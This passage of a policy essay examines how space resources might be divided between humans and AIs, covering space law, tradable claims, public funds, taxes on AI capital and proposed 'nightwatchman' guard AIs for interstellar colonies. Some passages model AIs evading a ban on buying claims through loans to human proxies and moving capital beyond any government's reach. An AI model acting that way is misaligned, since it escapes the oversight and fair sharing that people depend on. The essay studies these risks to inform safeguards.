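Under American law, a company that digs up a tonne of lunar ice owns the ice but not the crater. That distinction works well for a mine on the Moon but fails when machines can take apart a whole celestial body. A firm that mined an asteroid until nothing was left would have acquired all of it, and the plan for dismantling Mercury would likewise turn an entire planet into extracted material.

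The law is even less clear about sunlight. The American act defines a space resource as an abiotic resource in place in outer space and mentions water and minerals, but nobody has had reason to test whether light counts. A claimant hardly needs title to sunlight anyway, because a collector in a good orbit takes the light by being there, and Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty protects ownership of the collector. Other states would have a strong argument that a swarm of collectors around the whole Sun is appropriation by use and occupation, but the treaty sets no threshold between one satellite, which is plainly lawful, and a trillion.

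No international body allocates orbits around the Sun. The nearest precedent is geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation. In 1976 a group of equatorial states claimed the stretches above their own territory, but the space powers rejected the claims. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates positions and radio frequencies there, mostly in the order operators apply.

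None of these texts mentions AIs. The 2015 act treats any entity organised under the laws of an American state as a citizen, so an AI-run company of the kind proposed in Delaware would seem to qualify. Its gains would still be human wealth if its only member was human. An AI that owned itself would need a state willing to authorise and supervise it under Article VI. That requirement is a real safeguard, but one willing state out of nearly 200 would be enough to satisfy it.

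A legislature could grant AIs all the economic rights that *AI rights for human safety* proposes and still reserve first claims in space for humans. An AI that keeps the money it earns has given somebody something in return, which isn't true of an AI that takes sunlight. AIs would have a reason to trade peacefully with people even without a right to the Sun.

### Waiting before dividing anything

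William MacAskill would rather postpone the division, because nobody yet knows how to do it well. His Forethought essay on improving the long-run future lists several ways to limit claims. States could ban owning certain types or quantities of resources, or require many countries to approve each large claim. The limits could be temporary, or they could take effect only after a set event, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

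A trigger of this kind costs nothing today, which should make it easier to agree on, but it might leave little time to act. If space industry doubled every year while Earth's economy grew slowly, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to the same size in less than seven years, or less than seven months if it doubled every month. Space industry also needs a careful definition, because satellite services and their ground equipment already make up about 0.5% of world output.

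MacAskill's precedent for temporary rules is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years and took another four to bring them into force. Other countries found it easier to join an American-led project because its terms were not final. MacAskill also suggests that new space laws include a clause making any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, and expects little resistance while such claims seem remote.

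The main objection is that each party would gain by breaking the deal first. MacAskill answers that factories and launches are easy to see, so a rival would notice and respond, and both sides would do better by keeping to the deal year after year. This is fairly convincing for two governments, but less so when there are many parties. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that launch prices fell from about $50,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, which opened space to companies and universities as well as states. A ban would also need firmer terms than the Outer Space Treaty, which any member can leave on a year's notice. If industry doubled every year, a country that gave notice would have twice as much industry by the time it left.

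Delay could also lower the human share if claims are proportional to capital. Suppose humans own 95% of all capital now, but AI wealth grows ten percentage points a year faster than theirs. After a 20-year delay, humans would own 72% of capital and so get 72% of the frontier instead of 95%. Waiting helps humans only if governments use the time to agree on a different rule, or if human wealth is growing faster than AI wealth.

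American policy is moving the other way. Salter notes that SpaceX's filing to go public describes factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material. MacAskill thinks governments don't discuss large-scale claims because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

### Claims that people can sell

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, people receive claims to space that they can sell as soon as superintelligence arrives. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario's writers moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

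The scheme concerns other galaxies more than the Sun, but the same method would work for either. The scheme breaks the link between past wealth and new wealth on the first day, when a farmer in Malawi receives as much as a banker in London. What happens after that depends on the price of a share. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that most people would sell, or even could, because each share would be worth so much that all the money on Earth could buy only a few.

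That overlooks how cheaply people sell things they have no use for. If 4 billion people each accepted $1,000, a buyer could have half of all the shares for $4 trillion, about 1% of the value of the world's productive physical capital. Many of those sellers live on a few dollars a day and would much prefer the money to a remote claim on a star. The plan's writers have considered a waiting period before anyone may sell, but they find even this rather paternalistic.

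Since the human share falls only when AIs buy, a ban on selling to AIs would protect it with much less interference than a ban on all sales. AIs could try to evade the ban by lending money to human buyers on terms that left the AIs with the gains, so the ban would have to apply to sales that AIs profit from in this way as well as sales that make them the legal owners.

The critic who compared the plan to Russian privatisation wants to go further and forbid all sales. American law already stops people from selling their future Social Security benefits, and most countries ban the sale of organs. But a ban would block trades that benefit both sides, since a person who can't develop a share of an asteroid belt may have no better use for it than to sell it. Short leases would solve most of this problem, because the holder would collect rent and could renegotiate every few years. The rent would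 depend on how many firms competed for the lease. With a hundred firms bidding, it would come close to the whole surplus. If only one firm could reach the asteroids, it could offer almost nothing, and the ban on sales wouldn't help.

The Russian comparison only partly supports the critic. Many Russians sold their vouchers, which could be exchanged for company shares, cheaply, with inflation at about 2,500% in 1992. But some of the most valuable companies were sold another way. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks against its own holdings in oil and metals, failed to repay, and let the banks sell the shares, often to themselves. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that, so any scheme for space would need equally strict rules for whatever part governments keep.

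The critic also suggests allocating resources in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years and moving outward in shells of the same thickness. The first shell has seven times the volume of the initial sphere, so most resources would remain unallocated and people could correct mistakes made in the early rounds. AI 2040's own supplement discusses releasing 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. For the solar system, governments could license a tenth of the Sun's output at a time.

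Later rounds would give people a reason to copy themselves, or to raise many descendants who shared their aims, so as to collect more shares. The critic suggests counting all copies of a person as one claimant. It may be harder to stop the winners of one round from using their winnings to influence the rules of the next.

### Public funds and grants

Governments could also let firms claim unowned resources and take part of the gains for the public. The simplest way is a public wealth fund. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into one since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. A law could require each claimant in space to give 10% of its shares to such a fund. If the fund reinvested its earnings, the human share of wealth would settle at 10% or more, even if AIs owned everything else.

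A capital grant gives people the shares directly, usually when they reach adulthood, as Paine proposed. They can then invest as they like, and there is no shared fund for a minister to raid. But they can also sell the shares and spend the money, and once wages have disappeared, they won't be able to earn it back. A fund prevents this, but a government mistake in managing it would hurt everyone.

A plain cash dividend avoids both problems as long as it grows with the economy. In AI 2040, the citizen's dividend follows the supply of computing power and rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, equivalent to doubling every four months.

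Any national fund leaves out foreigners. If American firms did most of the claiming and paid into an American fund, Nigerians would get nothing from it. The law of the deep seabed shows how hard it is to include everyone. A 1982 UN convention makes the minerals there the common heritage of mankind and puts an international authority in charge of licences. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining beyond national waters. A sharing agreement needs the countries that expect to claim the most, but they have the least reason to join.

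### Taxes, and capital that leaves

A tax on AI-owned capital could maintain a human share even if humans started with nothing. Suppose AIs pay a fraction τ of their wealth to humans each year, humans spend a fraction c of their own, and both earn the same return. If the tax rate is lower than the spending rate, the human share of wealth settles at about

τ / c

The growth rate cancels out, as it did in the earlier formula for spending. The table assumes that humans spend 4% of their wealth a year.

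| Yearly tax on AI wealth | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 2% | 50% |

With a 1% tax, humans who began with nothing would own about 13% of all wealth after 20 years and 21% after 50. Both shares are far larger than the billionth that some writers would consider plenty, and the tax rate is low by present standards.

Collecting the tax is the hard part. Capital already moves between countries to avoid taxes, but it usually needs customers, workers and courts where it goes, which give governments some hold over it. A factory that copies itself from asteroid rock and sells to other machines needs none of these from Earth. Only the first machines have to leave, and after ten doublings more than 99.9% of the firm's equipment would be in space, where governments have no inspectors. If 1% of AI wealth stayed within governments' reach, a 1% tax would raise only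 0.01% of the total, and the human share would settle at 0.25%.

Owners could easily avoid a strict state's jurisdiction by registering their spacecraft in a lenient one, because the Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a spacecraft to the state that registered it. Shipowners have done this for decades by registering in Liberia or Panama. It isn't even clear which state would have jurisdiction over a collector that machines had built from Mercury's rock, since nobody would have launched it.

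A tax on sunlight would be much harder to escape than a tax on machines, because the Sun stays where it is. It would also do less damage. Brian Albrecht argues that a tax on capital lowers wages while people still work, because firms buy fewer of the machines that make workers productive. A charge for using sunlight doesn't reduce the supply, because nobody produces it. Even a steep charge might not delay construction much. By the earlier rough estimate, a collector near Mercury could produce enough in five years to build about 650 others. If its owner had to give up nine-tenths of the output, the remainder could still build 65, and the people who received the owner's payments could build collectors too.

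The form of payment matters as well as the rate. If governments auctioned the Sun's output for cash, bidders could not offer more than all the wealth that exists today. If the new wealth were 1,000 times that amount, even the highest possible bid would be only 0.1% of its value. A 20% royalty would be worth 200 times as much. But governments would collect the cash before the claimant grew powerful, while the royalty would depend on the claimant still paying once it had a billion times more energy than they did.

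### Guards that travel with the settlers

Within the solar system, distance isn't much of an obstacle to enforcement. A radio signal from Mercury takes at most about 12 minutes to reach Earth, and a sufficiently strong government could then act on the news. But the nearest other star is just over four light-years away. If a colony there doubled its industry every year and broke the rules, its industry would be nearly 20 times larger by the time anyone on Earth found out, and over 350 times larger by the time the fastest possible response arrived. For another galaxy, the delay is millions of years.

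In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, called a nightwatchman, to police the settlers. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and enforces contracts. AI 2040's space supplement mentions the idea in passing.

1. The nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony, and watches new industry and new AIs closely enough to remain so.
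2. It blocks theft of other people's resources, weapons that could destroy other colonies, and suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves.
3. It lets no probe leave for another star unless that probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and keeps to any rules against wasteful racing.
4. It receives changes to the rules from home, for instance after a vote.

A nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between parties in distant star systems. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will spend some resources on what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for 2 million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain the whole time. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could stop the cheating at once.

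Such a nightwatchman would protect small claims as well as large ones, but it would not decide who received them. Under a first-come, first-served rule, it would protect the claims of the AI that came first.

The people who made this proposal have serious doubts about it. A bad set of rules could become permanent, and they are glad that no past government could lock in its laws forever. The surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large factory in each star system. They suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

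They also worry that one bug could disable every guard at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one design fails. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, relying on a single design means a 1% chance that every colony loses its guard. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%. Ten designs are better for protecting property, because theft in a tenth of the colonies is a smaller disaster than theft everywhere. One design would be safer if a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, which some speculative physics allows.

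The scheme depends on whether engineers can build an AI that provably enforces a narrow set of rules and nothing else. If they can't, Forethought's authors would probably oppose it. Even if they can, governments would need to agree on the requirement before the first probe leaves, because an unguarded probe travelling at close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch.
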